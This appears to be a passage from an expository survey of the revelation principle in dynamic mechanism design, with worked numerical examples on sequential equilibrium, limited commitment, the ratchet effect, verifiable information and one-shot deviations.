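| k | Free pass, then C and p | Mistake after an ordinary recommendation | Player 2's belief in the free-pass explanation |
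|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 74% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 99.6% |

In the limit, Player 2 is certain of (C, p) and is willing to punish. Player 1 is also willing to report honestly in every case, because her report has almost no effect on whether she is punished. She almost certainly escapes punishment after a free pass and almost certainly suffers it after disobeying an ordinary recommendation. The probability of a free pass goes to zero, so in the limit the players produce exactly the target outcome.

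In this game, the existing messages would be enough. The mediator never needs to send "C" as a real recommendation, so it could use "C" as the free pass. The mechanism would then be direct in form, although Player 1 would not obey "C".

Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example to four players to show that restricting the mediator to recommending actions can lose outcomes even if the designer no longer insists that players obey. Player 1 may deviate early on, and part of her punishment is that Player 2 plays C. The mediator therefore needs "C" as an instruction to play C and cannot also use it as permission to choose freely. Only "A" and "B" are left for other uses, so the player who has to complete the punishment can never assign a probability above one half to the facts that would justify it.

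Private messages to agents also matter when several designers compete. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) let each designer privately give agents different information about how her mechanism works. They find that this can support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot.

### Codominated actions

To work out which outcomes can occur in a sequential equilibrium, a designer needs to know which actions a mediator could persuade a player to take. Myerson introduced *codominated actions* for this purpose in 1986. Roughly, an action is codominated if no belief consistent with everything a player has seen could make her willing to take it, assuming that nobody will take a codominated action from then on.

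For example, suppose a supplier decides whether to deliver goods or destroy them, and at the same time a buyer decides whether to hold an emergency stock. Destroying the goods costs the supplier 10 whatever the buyer does. The emergency stock costs the buyer 3 and saves her 8 if the supplier destroys the goods.

Destroying the goods is dominated, so the supplier would never obey a recommendation to do it. Holding the stock is not dominated, because it is worthwhile for the buyer if she puts the chance of destruction above 3/8. But no mediator could honestly give her that belief, because the supplier would ignore the recommendation it depends on. Holding the stock is therefore codominated too.

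The answer changes if the supplier moves in January and the buyer moves in February without knowing what he did. She can now believe that he has already destroyed the goods by mistake, so holding the stock is no longer codominated. A player can suspect any past mistake that fits what she has seen, but she cannot expect anyone to take a dominated action later.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's game, C is codominated because it is strictly dominated. Punishing is codominated if the choices match, since a match proves that Player 1 did not choose C. If the choices differ, punishing is not codominated, because Player 1 might have chosen C and seen p.

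### Which outcomes a designer can attain

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem is that some mechanism, with whatever messages it needs, can produce an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when a truthful and obedient Nash equilibrium produces the same outcome and never uses a codominated action, even after events that should not happen. The manager's plan fails this test because the mediator might recommend action a to a rigid manager. The target in the three-period game passes because the mediator recommends punishment only after a mismatch.

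Finding the outcomes that can be implemented in sequential equilibrium is much easier than the definition of sequential equilibrium suggests. The designer finds the codominated actions by working backwards from the last period, and deletes them from the game. She then looks for truthful and obedient Nash equilibria in the remaining game, whose outcomes are the solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities. She needs free passes only if she wants to write down the sequential equilibrium itself, and then one extra message per player per period is always enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this result an "implementation revelation principle" in a 2019 draft. The usual communication revelation principle is stronger, because it also guarantees that the direct mechanism has a truthful and obedient equilibrium of the same kind.

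Myerson had already proved a similar characterisation for his own concept, *sequential communication equilibrium*, in which beliefs come from a *conditional probability system*. Such a system assigns a probability to every event given any other, even when that other event has probability zero. If C contains B and B contains A, the probability of A given C must equal the probability of A given B multiplied by the probability of B given C.

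Sugaya and Wolitzky use free passes to show that sequential equilibrium can support everything Myerson's concept allows. This was not obvious, because under Myerson's concept a player can believe that her own past mistake is linked to a mistake the mediator is about to make, whereas the trembles in a sequential equilibrium are independent.

Their proof starts from an equilibrium of the game without a mediator that is robust to small trembles. With probability √ε, the mediator sends a player a free pass, which tells her that everyone is playing this equilibrium. Her reports then almost certainly won't matter, so she may as well be honest. A player with a pass trembles with probability √ε, so to the other players she appears to tremble with probability √ε × √ε = ε. If ε is 0.0001, each step has probability 0.01. The mediator can then base its own rarer trembles on the honest reports, and choose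 their probabilities so that each player's beliefs make it optimal to follow her recommendation.

A player may also receive two surprising recommendations, and the belief that supports the second may contradict the one that supported the first. In the construction, she then attributes the first recommendation to a different slip than she did before. She may regret following it, but she is still willing to follow the second.

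### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The ordinary revelation principle holds again if the designer accepts a more permissive equilibrium concept. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a family of concepts that require players to act optimally given their beliefs but place weaker restrictions on beliefs after unexpected events. Sugaya and Wolitzky define a version called *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which all players derive their beliefs from one common conditional probability system. Under this version, every attainable outcome can be achieved by a direct mechanism in which players report truthfully and follow recommendations.

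In the three-period game, if Player 1 chooses C by mistake, she can now believe that the mediator has mistakenly adopted a plan that never punishes, so she has no reason to lie. This belief replaces the free pass, so the mediator does not need an extra message.

The attainable outcomes are the same under this concept, sequential equilibrium, and any concept between the two in strictness, including several common versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A designer who only wants to know which outcomes are attainable can therefore use whichever concept is most convenient.

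Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, build on this result. They take the rules of a game as given and ask what a designer can achieve by choosing what the players learn during play. They imagine a mediator who knows everything that has happened and recommends an action to each player at every stage. Their argument works for any equilibrium concept that has a revelation principle, including the conditional probability version.

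In their opening example, Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and Player 2 then chooses left or right without seeing her choice. If they play top and left, each gets 2. If they play bottom and left, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 0. Right always gives Player 2 a payoff of 1, and Player 1 also gets 1 if she chose bottom. Player 1 always does better with bottom, so if Player 2 learns nothing about her choice, they end up at bottom and right. If the designer lets Player 2 see her choice, they can reach top and left.

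The designer can do even better for Player 1 by privately telling her "top" or "bottom" with equal odds, then telling Player 2 "left" if Player 1 obeyed and "right" if not. Player 1 then gets 2 or 3, an average of 2.5. Player 2 gets 2 or 0, an average of 1, which is no worse than always choosing right. If Player 1 hears "top" and chooses bottom, she gets 1 instead of 2.

In equilibrium, Player 2 is never told to play "right", so Nash equilibrium does not require him to be willing to obey that recommendation. He is willing to obey it if he assigns probability at least 1/2 to Player 1 having chosen bottom, and nothing he has seen rules out that belief. The threat is therefore credible, unlike the threat to the rigid manager.

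Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, studies the related question of whether a designer gains by having agents move in turn instead of all at once. Xiong proves revelation principles for a wide range of solution concepts, including perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For one class of concepts, which Xiong calls additive, the order of moves does not affect what the designer can implement.

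### Settings where the problem does not arise

Sugaya and Wolitzky identify five kinds of game in which the ordinary revelation principle does hold for sequential equilibrium:

| Setting | What it looks like | Why the principle holds |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | No player can ever be sure that another has deviated. | Everything a player sees is either expected or follows her own deviation. Changing what she does after her own deviation does not affect the others' incentives. |
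| One agent | Only one person reports and acts, such as the café owner. | The argument for full support applies, since nobody else can deviate. |
| Pure adverse selection | Players report their types, and the mediator chooses everything else. | Players take no actions, so the mediator has no recommendations to justify. |
| Social learning | Each player acts in one period, and her payoff depends only on her own action and an unknown fact, such as the quality of a restaurant. | Her action does not affect anyone else's payoff, so changing it after a surprise cannot upset their incentives. |
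| Pure moral hazard | Players take hidden actions, payoffs add up over time, and private signals do not affect payoffs. | The set of codominated actions does not depend on past events, so the mediator needs no reports to support a recommendation. |

In the first four settings, every Nash outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. In games of pure moral hazard, the revelation principle holds, but sequential equilibrium can rule out some Nash outcomes.

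Most work on dynamic mechanisms with private types studies pure adverse selection. Pavan and colleagues' model is one example, because agents only report and the mechanism determines the allocations and payments. The direct version of the airline's menu is another, because the airline decides who travels. In these settings, a designer can usually use Nash equilibrium and direct mechanisms without worrying about free passes.

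The principle can fail only when there are several agents and the game has both hidden types and hidden actions. Suppose two employees privately learn how difficult their tasks are and privately choose how hard to work, and the firm relies on each to report or penalise the other's slacking. The firm may then need one employee to believe something specific about what the other did and saw, and only the other can supply that information.

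### Infinite games and infallible mediators

Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorems on stricter equilibrium concepts, like their proof for Nash equilibrium, cover only finite games. Much of the literature on dynamic mechanisms instead allows a continuum of types, so that calculus can be used on the incentive constraints. The standard definition of sequential equilibrium does not cover games where a player has a continuum of actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that the revelation principle for conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends to infinite games under suitable technical conditions.

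Two 2026 papers handle the problem of definition differently. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, define sequential equilibrium for games where players' information varies continuously with past actions. They show that such equilibria exist, and that their definition gives the same strategies as the old one in standard finite games. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies players who choose from a continuum of public commitments before they communicate. It requires sequential equilibrium in the finite game that follows each commitment, and avoids using trembles at the commitment stage.

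The theorems also depend on whether players think the mediator can make mistakes. If they regard it as infallible, as they might with a well-tested computer program, they must attribute a surprising recommendation to another player's deviation. Gerardi and Myerson study this stricter version in games with one action stage and find that a player may then need more possible reports than she has types, even though the mediator only recommends actions.

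In Gerardi and Myerson's example, Player 1 must be willing to obey two different recommendations, both of which follow an impossible report by Player 2. She will obey the first only if she thinks Player 2 is of a certain type with probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and the second only if she puts that probability between 1/9 and 1/3. With direct reports, one false report leads to either recommendation with equal probability, so she has to hold the same belief after both. Gerardi and Myerson add two more reports, which Player 2 should never use, and choose the probabilities of his mistakes so that her belief is 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

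With three or more players, the designer can achieve as much in these games with an infallible mediator as with one that trembles. Each player reports a type and a number, and the mediator uses the second-highest number to decide which plan to follow. In equilibrium, everyone reports 1. No player can change the plan alone, so nobody has a reason to report a higher number. But a player who receives an unexpected recommendation can believe that two others reported higher numbers by mistake, so the recommendation can be explained without a tremble by the mediator.

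This device is not available with two players, so the designer may no longer be able to implement some outcomes. In another of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, Player 1 will carry out a threat only if she is certain that Player 2 is about to take action e, and Player 2 will take e only if he is certain that she will not carry out the threat. If the mediator can make mistakes, both players can hold these beliefs at once, because Player 2 has received an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to expect the threat. If the mediator cannot make mistakes, the threat can arise only after Player 2 has sent a wrong message. Since he knows that he sent it, he has to allow for the threat and no longer wants to take e.

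Sugaya and Wolitzky report that their results for full support, single agents and social learning still hold when the mediator cannot tremble. For pure adverse selection, an approximate version of the result holds, so whether the mediator can tremble is "almost irrelevant" in the settings that most papers on dynamic mechanisms study.

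## When the designer cannot commit or the agent cannot send every report

Forges's theorem and its stricter versions assume that the designer follows the announced rules in every period and that agents can send any report, true or false. If either assumption fails, it may be impossible to replace a mechanism with a direct one in which agents report truthfully. This can happen even with a single agent, where the problems with sequential equilibrium don't arise.

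### A seller who sets new terms each period

Suppose a seller can provide a service in each of two periods at no cost. The buyer values the service at 3 per period with probability 1/4 and at 1 per period with probability 3/4. Her value is the same in both periods, only she knows it, and neither side discounts the future. The seller can commit to this period's terms but not to the next period's. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies trade of this kind, in which a buyer gradually reveals her value and the parties may be unable to commit not to exploit that information.

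If the seller charges 1 in the first period, both types buy and he learns nothing. In the second period he can charge 1 and sell for certain, or charge 3 and expect 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. He charges 1 again and earns 2 in total.

In the usual replacement, the seller asks the buyer for her value and provides the first-period service at a price of 1 whatever she answers. If he could commit, he would also promise the same price in the second period, and she would have no reason to lie. Without commitment, he charges 3 in the second period if she answers "3". A buyer with value 3 then gains 2 over the two periods if she answers honestly, but 4 if she says "1", which is what she gained under the old contract.

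Without commitment, the proof fails at the claim that honest reporting reproduces the old outcome. The full-commitment proof assumes that the later rules are fixed functions of the messages. Under the old contract, both types accepted the same offer, so the seller had learned nothing about the buyer's type when he set the second-period price. In the direct mechanism, the two types send different reports, and the seller cannot commit to ignoring the difference when he sets that price, even though the first-period rule ignores it.

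The seller could try to make honesty worthwhile by changing the first-period terms. Suppose a report of v leads to service with probability q(v) and a payment of x(v). After an honest report, the second-period price equals the buyer's value, so she gains nothing more. If her value is 3 and she claims 1, she gains 2 in the second period. If her value is 1 and she claims 3, she faces a price of 3 and doesn't buy. Honesty therefore requires:

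3q(3) − x(3) ≥ 3q(1) − x(1) + 2

q(1) − x(1) ≥ q(3) − x(3)

Adding the two inequalities gives 2[q(3) − q(1)] ≥ 2. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, q(3) must be 1 and q(1) must be 0, so the seller has to exclude the low-value buyer in the first period. A buyer who gets nothing will not pay, so x(1) is at most 0, and the first inequality then limits x(3) to 1. The seller therefore earns at most 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 in the first period. In the second, he knows the buyer's value and earns 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. His total is at most 1.75, which is 0.25 less than he earns by learning nothing.

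With a third possible value, full honesty is impossible. Suppose the service could also be worth 2. The same two inequalities apply to each pair of neighbouring values, so the probability of service would have to rise by 1 between values 1 and 2 and by 1 again between values 2 and 3. If the players discount the second period by a factor δ, each rise must be at least δ, so n types can all be honest only if (n − 1)δ ≤ 1. For any positive δ, this condition fails once there are enough types.

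### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. An agent who performs well today faces more demanding terms tomorrow, so she holds back. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that central planners typically revise a firm's incentives based on its past performance. Factory workers on piece rates similarly worry that management will cut the rate if they produce much more than the standard.

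Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a regulator and a firm that must carry out a project in each of two periods. The project costs c = β − e, where β is the firm's inefficiency and e is its manager's effort. The regulator observes the cost but not β or e. He offers a payment that depends on the first-period cost, updates his beliefs about β, and then offers new terms, which the firm can refuse.

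With commitment, the regulator would offer the best one-period scheme twice. Any plan with different terms in the two periods is equivalent to a lottery between two one-period schemes, and averaging the terms does at least as well. The same argument applies to the service example, so the seller could not earn more than 2 even with full commitment. Weak commitment does not reduce his earnings as long as he does not ask for the buyer's value.

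When β can take any value in an interval, Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal itself. If one did, the regulator would know β exactly in the second period and leave the firm no profit. But a firm could pose as one whose β is higher by 0.01. If honesty were the best choice for the first period alone, this lie would reduce the firm's first-period profit only by an amount on the order of 0.01 squared. In the second period, the firm could meet its target with 0.01 less effort, a gain of about 0.01, which exceeds the loss.

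If the regulator tried to offset this gain by paying more for low costs, a slightly less efficient firm would pose as a more efficient one, collect the first-period payment and quit. Let g be the rate at which the firm's first-period profit changes as it claims a higher β. Then g must be at least 0 to deter the firm from posing as more efficient, and g + δ must be at most 0 to deter it from posing as less efficient. These conditions cannot both hold if δ is positive.

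Some types must therefore produce at the same cost as others. Laffont and Tirole find that when the range of possible β is small, the best scheme involves a great deal of this pooling, even where a one-period regulator would separate every type. They consider weak commitment realistic because one administration can't bind the next and contracts can't describe tasks and technologies that don't exist yet. The result also depends on the firm's freedom to leave. In work they cite by David Baron and David Besanko, the firm commits to stay, the regulator commits to treat it fairly, and the types can separate in the first period.

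### Telling the truth only some of the time

Partial revelation is also possible. Suppose the buyer's value is 3 with probability 3/5 instead of 1/4. With commitment, the seller would charge 3 in both periods and earn 2 × 3/5 × 3 = 3.6. Without commitment, he cannot earn this much. If every high-value buyer bought at 3 in the first period, the seller would infer that anyone who refused had a low value, and he would cut the price to 1 in the second. High-value buyers would then refuse too.

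If the seller insists on full revelation, he again has to exclude low-value buyers in the first period and charge the others only 1. He earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. If he charges everyone 1 in the first period and 3 in the second, he also earns 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8.

He can do better if high-value buyers are honest only some of the time. Suppose he sells at 3 to anyone who reports 3, and sells nothing in the first period to anyone who reports 1. High-value buyers report 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. On average, four buyers in ten report 3 and six report 1, two of whom are lying. The seller then believes that a buyer who reported 1 has a value of 3 with probability 1/3, so he expects to earn 1 from her whether he charges 3 or 1. If he charges 3, high-value buyers gain nothing from either report, so they are willing to mix. The seller earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in the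 first period and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in the second, or 3 in total.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, prove a general result of this kind for mechanisms with one agent, whose message the designer sees. They consider equilibria that are efficient, in the sense that no other equilibrium of any mechanism gives the designer more while leaving every type of agent with the same payoff. For any such equilibrium, the designer can use a direct mechanism with no more messages than types that gives everyone the same payoffs. Truth-telling is an optimal strategy in this direct mechanism, but the agent may not tell the truth with certainty.

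Evans and Reiche (2007) explain the reasoning in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*. Each message leaves the designer with some belief about the agent's type, and the average of these beliefs, weighted by how often the agent sends each message, is the designer's original belief. If there are more messages than types, some of these beliefs can be dropped and the rest reweighted to give the same average. The agent can therefore stop sending some messages and change how often it sends the others, with every type scaling the probability of a given message by the same factor. The remaining messages still lead to the same beliefs, so the designer responds to them as before. Each type uses only messages that were already optimal for it, so no type gains or loses. Because the original equilibrium was efficient, the designer's payoff does not change either.

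### Why a second agent breaks the result

That last step can fail if the change affects someone else. In a 2000 companion paper, Bester and Strausz gave a counterexample with two agents, which Evans and Reiche describe. The designer chooses a number y. Agent 1 is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, and agent 2 has no private information. The designer wants y to be 0 for type 1 and 2 for type 2. Agent 1's ideal is 0.5 or 1.5, and agent 2's is always 1. Each player's loss is the squared distance between y and their ideal, multiplied by ten for agent 2.

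Suppose agent 1 has three messages: one that only type 1 sends, one that only type 2 sends, and one that both types send half the time. The designer responds with 0, 2 and 1 respectively. Type 1 is indifferent between 0 and 1, and type 2 between 1 and 2, so both are willing to mix. With only two messages, agent 1 can either reveal her type or reveal nothing:

| Messages | Designer | Either type of agent 1 | Agent 2 |
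|---|---|---|---|
| Three, with partial revelation | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |
| Two, with full revelation | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| Two, with no revelation | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

Dropping the shared message helps the designer but hurts agent 2, and keeping only that message does the opposite. No equilibrium with two messages leaves both the designer and agent 2 at least as well off as they were with three.

A payment can solve the problem in this example. If agent 1 reveals nothing, the designer and agent 2 lose a total of 1, compared with 5.5 in the three-message equilibrium. Agent 2 could pay the designer 0.5 in advance, and both would be at least as well off as in that equilibrium. Evans and Reiche show that such payments restore the result whenever only one agent has private information and everyone's payoff is linear in money.

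Payments are not enough if two agents have private information. In another example, Evans and Reiche give two agents two equally likely types each. With three messages for agent 1 and two for agent 2, the players' expected payoffs can add up to 13/8. With two messages each, the total is always lower. Agent 2 will reveal his type only if the designer sometimes takes a compromise action, and the designer takes that action only when unsure about agent 1's type. Agent 1 therefore has to hide her type some of the time, and she needs a third message to do this with the smallest loss in payoffs.

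### Reporting to a device that outputs a belief

Another way to restore the replacement is to let the agent report to a device that does not pass on everything it receives. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, consider one agent and a designer who can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones. The agent sends a private message to the mechanism, which produces an allocation and a public output. Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem covers only mechanisms whose output reveals the message.

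In Doval and Skreta's direct mechanisms, the agent reports her type and the mechanism outputs a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible type. The allocation can be random, but its odds depend only on this belief. They prove that these mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of every mechanism of the general kind. In the new equilibrium, the agent always takes part and reports truthfully, and the designer's belief after seeing the output matches the output.

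In the service example where the buyer's value is 3 with probability 3/5, the device now randomizes in place of the high-value buyer. If the buyer reports 3, the device outputs "certainly 3" with probability 2/3 and "3 with probability 1/3" otherwise. If she reports 1, it always produces the second output. The seller offers the service at a price of 3 after the first output and provides nothing after the second. The outputs are consistent with Bayes' rule, since two of every six buyers who receive the second output have a value of 3. The buyer now always reports truthfully, and the seller earns 3 as before.

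The designer's problem then has four kinds of constraint:

- The agent must be willing to take part.
- She must not gain by misreporting, given that she will choose her best response to whatever terms follow.
- The outputs must be correct beliefs, so that they average to the designer's original belief.
- The next period's terms must be the best ones for the designer given the belief just produced.

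The fourth constraint is the designer's own sequential rationality, which a designer with full commitment does not face. Because of this constraint, the best device in the example never lets the probability the seller assigns to a value of 3 fall below 1/3. Below that point, he would cut the second-period price to 1.

To see what this costs him, suppose he provides the service to a low-value buyer in some period. He can collect 1 from her, but he must leave 2 more to every high-value buyer, because high-value buyers could have pretended to have low values. There are 1.5 high-value buyers for each low-value one, so the net effect is 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −2. Serving a high-value buyer is worth 3. Among buyers for whom the device outputs a probability of μ that the value is 3, serving everyone is worth 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 per buyer, and serving only those with high values is worth 3μ.

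In the first period, the seller serves the whole group if 5μ − 2 is positive. In the second, he serves only high-value buyers if μ is at least 1/3. If μ is lower, he charges 1 and serves everyone, even if he would have liked to promise a higher price.

| Beliefs the device can output | Value per buyer over two periods | Seller's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3/5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0 or 1 | −2 or 6 | 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 6 = 2.8 |
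| 1/3 or 1 | 1 or 6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 |

No other set of beliefs does better than the one in the last row. If the seller could commit not to cut the price for buyers he knew had a value of 1, their value in the second row would rise from −2 to 0, and he would earn 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

Doval and Skreta's proof shows why the agent can report just her type and the device can output just a belief. In a longer relationship, the agent could also base her message on what she told earlier mechanisms. But the designer never saw those messages, and they do not affect the agent's payoff, so they can change her behaviour only if she is indifferent. Doval and Skreta construct an equivalent equilibrium in which she ignores them. Two output signals that lead to the same belief give the designer the same information about the agent, but the original mechanism might have used them to randomise the allocation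 or to select among future equilibria. Random allocations can replace the signals in randomising the allocation, and a public random draw can replace them in selecting the equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the agent's type stays fixed and that the designer has no private information. In an earlier version of *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2020) extended it to Markov environments in which the agent's type changes. In these environments, the agent needs to report only her current type.

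The 2022 version also covers a continuum of types. Doval and Skreta find that a seller of a durable good can earn strictly more by combining posted prices with rationing than by using the best posted prices alone. Skreta had earlier found posted prices to be optimal, but only among mechanisms whose output reveals the buyer's message.

The designer must still commit not to look inside the device. If the seller could read the buyer's report, the original problem would return. Doval and Skreta leave open what happens if only the designer sees the output. He would then have private information, and the agent could infer some of it from the next mechanism he offered.

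### When some reports are impossible

An agent may be unable to tell certain lies. For example, someone with $10 cannot pretend to have $20 if she has to show the money. Such limits help the designer by ruling out some deviations, but they can also break the revelation principle. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) shows that this can happen even with one agent, one report and full commitment.

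Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells their three-type example, which can be read as a story about an employer and a worker. The worker is a novice, an intermediate or an expert, and she has to show a certificate. She can exaggerate her level by one step but cannot understate it. The employer offers either a junior or a senior post:

| Worker | Certificates she can show | Payoff from junior post | Payoff from senior post |
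|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice, intermediate | 10 | 15 |
| Intermediate | Intermediate, expert | 5 | 10 |
| Expert | Expert | 10 | 15 |

The employer wants to give senior posts to intermediates and experts only. She can reserve these posts for workers who show an expert certificate. Experts and intermediates both show one, and novices cannot. Everyone gets the intended post, but intermediates get theirs by lying about their skill.

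A truthful version would have to give the senior post to anyone who shows an intermediate certificate, so novices would show one and get senior posts too. No rule that relies on truthful certificates can therefore produce the intended outcome.

This breaks the usual proof, which matches each lie in the truthful version to a deviation that was possible under the old rule. In the truthful version, a novice who shows an intermediate certificate gets what an intermediate used to get by showing an expert certificate. The novice could not have shown an expert certificate under the old rule, so her new lie matches nothing she could have done before.

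Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules this out. It requires that if type A can report B, and type B can report C, then type A can report C. The example violates it because a novice can pass as an intermediate and an intermediate can pass as an expert, but a novice cannot pass as an expert. If novices could show all three certificates, the condition would hold, but no rule based on certificates could keep them out of senior posts. If novices could show only their own certificate, the condition would also hold, and the truthful rule would work.

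Many realistic restrictions are nested. If people can hide money but not invent it, someone with $30 can pose as someone with $20, who can pose as someone with $10, and the person with $30 can also pose as the person with $10. Limits on how far a person can exaggerate usually aren't nested, because two small exaggerations may add up to a forbidden one. Singh and Wittman (2001) describe the condition as necessary and sufficient for the revelation principle to hold with partial verification, and argue that it may be too restrictive for economic applications. The condition is necessary in the sense that if it fails, the principle fails for some preferences and some goals of the designer, though not for all.

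Strausz restores the principle by making the evidence part of the outcome. The worker first reports her level, and she can claim any level without proof. The mechanism then specifies both a post and a certificate she must show. Someone who claims to be a novice gets a junior post and must show a novice certificate. Someone who claims to be an intermediate or an expert gets a senior post and must show an expert certificate. All three types can now be honest, and a novice gains nothing by claiming to be an intermediate because she cannot produce the expert certificate.

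This works only if the employer can insist on a particular certificate. If workers can show whatever they like, she needs an outcome, such as a large fine, that is bad enough to deter every type from showing the wrong certificate. Strausz finds that when such an outcome exists, rules based only on messages and certificates can implement everything his extended mechanisms can, although the worker may not always be truthful under these simpler rules.

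In a dynamic contract, what an agent can credibly report may change with her type, so the same question arises in every period. The reporting restriction in Noah Williams's model of insurance is disputed for a related reason. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (October 2026) proves a dynamic revelation principle for AI agents that can hide abilities but not fake them, assuming full commitment and nested restrictions on reports.

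### Several designers at once

When designers compete, an agent's report of his type can also omit information that a designer wants, even if each designer can commit fully and agents can send any message. Suppose two manufacturers sell through the same retailers. A retailer who deals with one manufacturer also knows what the other has offered, and the first manufacturer may want her terms to depend on that offer. A report of the retailer's costs and local demand would not include it.

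A designer could ask agents to describe her rivals' mechanisms, but her rivals may also ask agents about hers, which leads to an infinite regress. Earlier work found message spaces rich enough to handle this regress, but they are not enough once designers use the private messages that Attar and colleagues study, as when an auctioneer reveals her reserve price to only one bidder. In one of their examples, private information of this kind makes an agent unwilling to join the others in punishing the designer, so she can guarantee herself a higher payoff than any standard mechanism would give her.

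In their own revelation principle, each designer sends private signals to the agents and then asks each agent for an *extended type*, which consists of his original type and the signals he received from the other designers. With at least two agents, one round of signals followed by one round of truthful reports can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of these games, even when the games have many rounds of communication.

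## When it is enough to check one misreport at a time

To check whether a direct mechanism is incentive compatible, designers usually consider only single misreports. This shortcut assumes that an agent who has lied once will go back to telling the truth. Economists often justify it by the one-shot deviation principle, but that principle also requires checking what the agent would do after a lie. In Markov environments, there is a proof that she would want to return to telling the truth.

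### What the one-shot deviation principle says

A complete strategy specifies what to do after every possible history, including histories that would never arise if the agent followed it. By the *one-shot deviation principle*, such a strategy is optimal after every history if the agent can never gain by changing what she does at one history and keeping the rest of the strategy. The principle holds whenever the number of periods is finite.

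The designer can apply the principle to truth-telling by using the strongly truthful strategy. For the café owner over two months, this strategy covers ten histories. Two are in June, one for each level of demand. The other eight are in July, because June demand, the June report and July demand can each be high or low. In four of those eight, the June report was false.

The single-misreport test covers the two June histories and the four July histories that follow an honest report. The one-shot deviation principle also requires checking the other four July histories, where an owner who lied in June considers lying again. Over three months, the test covers only 14 of 42 histories.

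The designer could instead apply the principle to a strategy in which the owner reports truthfully on the path of play but lies again after a lie. For June, she would then have to check a lie followed by the best possible July report, which means working out what an owner who lied in June would report in July.

### A contract that passes the test

Suppose the roaster offers a large or a small delivery each month. The large one is worth $100 to the café if demand is high and $40 if it is low. The small one is worth $50 or $30. July demand is high with probability 0.8 after a high June and 0.3 after a low June. The terms are as follows:

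| June report | June delivery and bill | July terms for a report of "high" | July terms for a report of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large, $60 | Large, $50 | Small, $20 |
| Low | Small, $20 | Large, $65 | Small, $20 |

In July, the owner's gains are:

| June report | High July demand: truth | High July demand: lie | Low July demand: truth | Low July demand: lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $50 | $30 | $10 | −$10 |
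| Low | $35 | $30 | $10 | −$25 |

Truthful reporting is better in every case. The table does not use the true level of June demand, so its figures are the same whether the June report was true or false. The four checks for July histories with a true June report therefore also cover the four with a false one.

In June, an owner with high demand expects 40 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = $82 if she reports honestly in both months. If she reports "low" in June and is honest in July, she expects 30 + 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = $60. An owner with low demand expects $27.50 from honesty and $2 from a single June lie, so the contract passes the test.

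Now take a plan with two lies. An owner with low June demand intends to report "high" in June and "low" in July whatever happens. Her expected gain is −20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = −$4. If she instead reports honestly in July, it rises to $2. If she also reports honestly in June, it rises to $27.50.

### The general argument

In the Markov environments of Pavan and colleagues, an agent's past types affect neither her future payoffs nor her future types, given her current type and past allocations.

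Consider an agent who has lied at some point. Her *honest counterpart* is an agent with the same current type, the same past reports and the same past allocations, whose reports were all true. For every plan the two might follow from now on, their expected future payoffs are equal, because the only difference between them lies in past types that no longer matter. The proof then works backwards:

1. In the last period, the honest counterpart has one report left to make. The single-misreport test shows that truth is best for her, so it is also best for the agent who lied.
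2. In the period before, the test shows that the counterpart cannot gain by lying now and telling the truth in the last period. By step 1, no other last report would serve her better after that lie, so she cannot gain from any plan covering the two periods. Neither can the agent who lied.
3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

Telling the truth is therefore optimal after every history, and the agent does at least as well by replacing the lies in any finite plan with the truth, starting with the last lie and working backwards. The test has to hold after every honest history separately. A July lie that loses money on average across June histories could still be profitable after some of them, and the agent could lie only after those.

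Pavan and colleagues also use the honest counterpart to compare equilibria. If a mechanism has an on-path truthful equilibrium, truthful reporting is optimal for the counterpart in all remaining periods. It must then also be optimal for the agent who lied, so the same mechanism has a strongly truthful equilibrium. In a Markov environment, a designer therefore loses nothing by considering only strongly truthful equilibria. The designer must still find rules under which no single misreport benefits the agent, and Pavan and colleagues do this using a condition called integral monotonicity.

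### Where the argument uses each assumption

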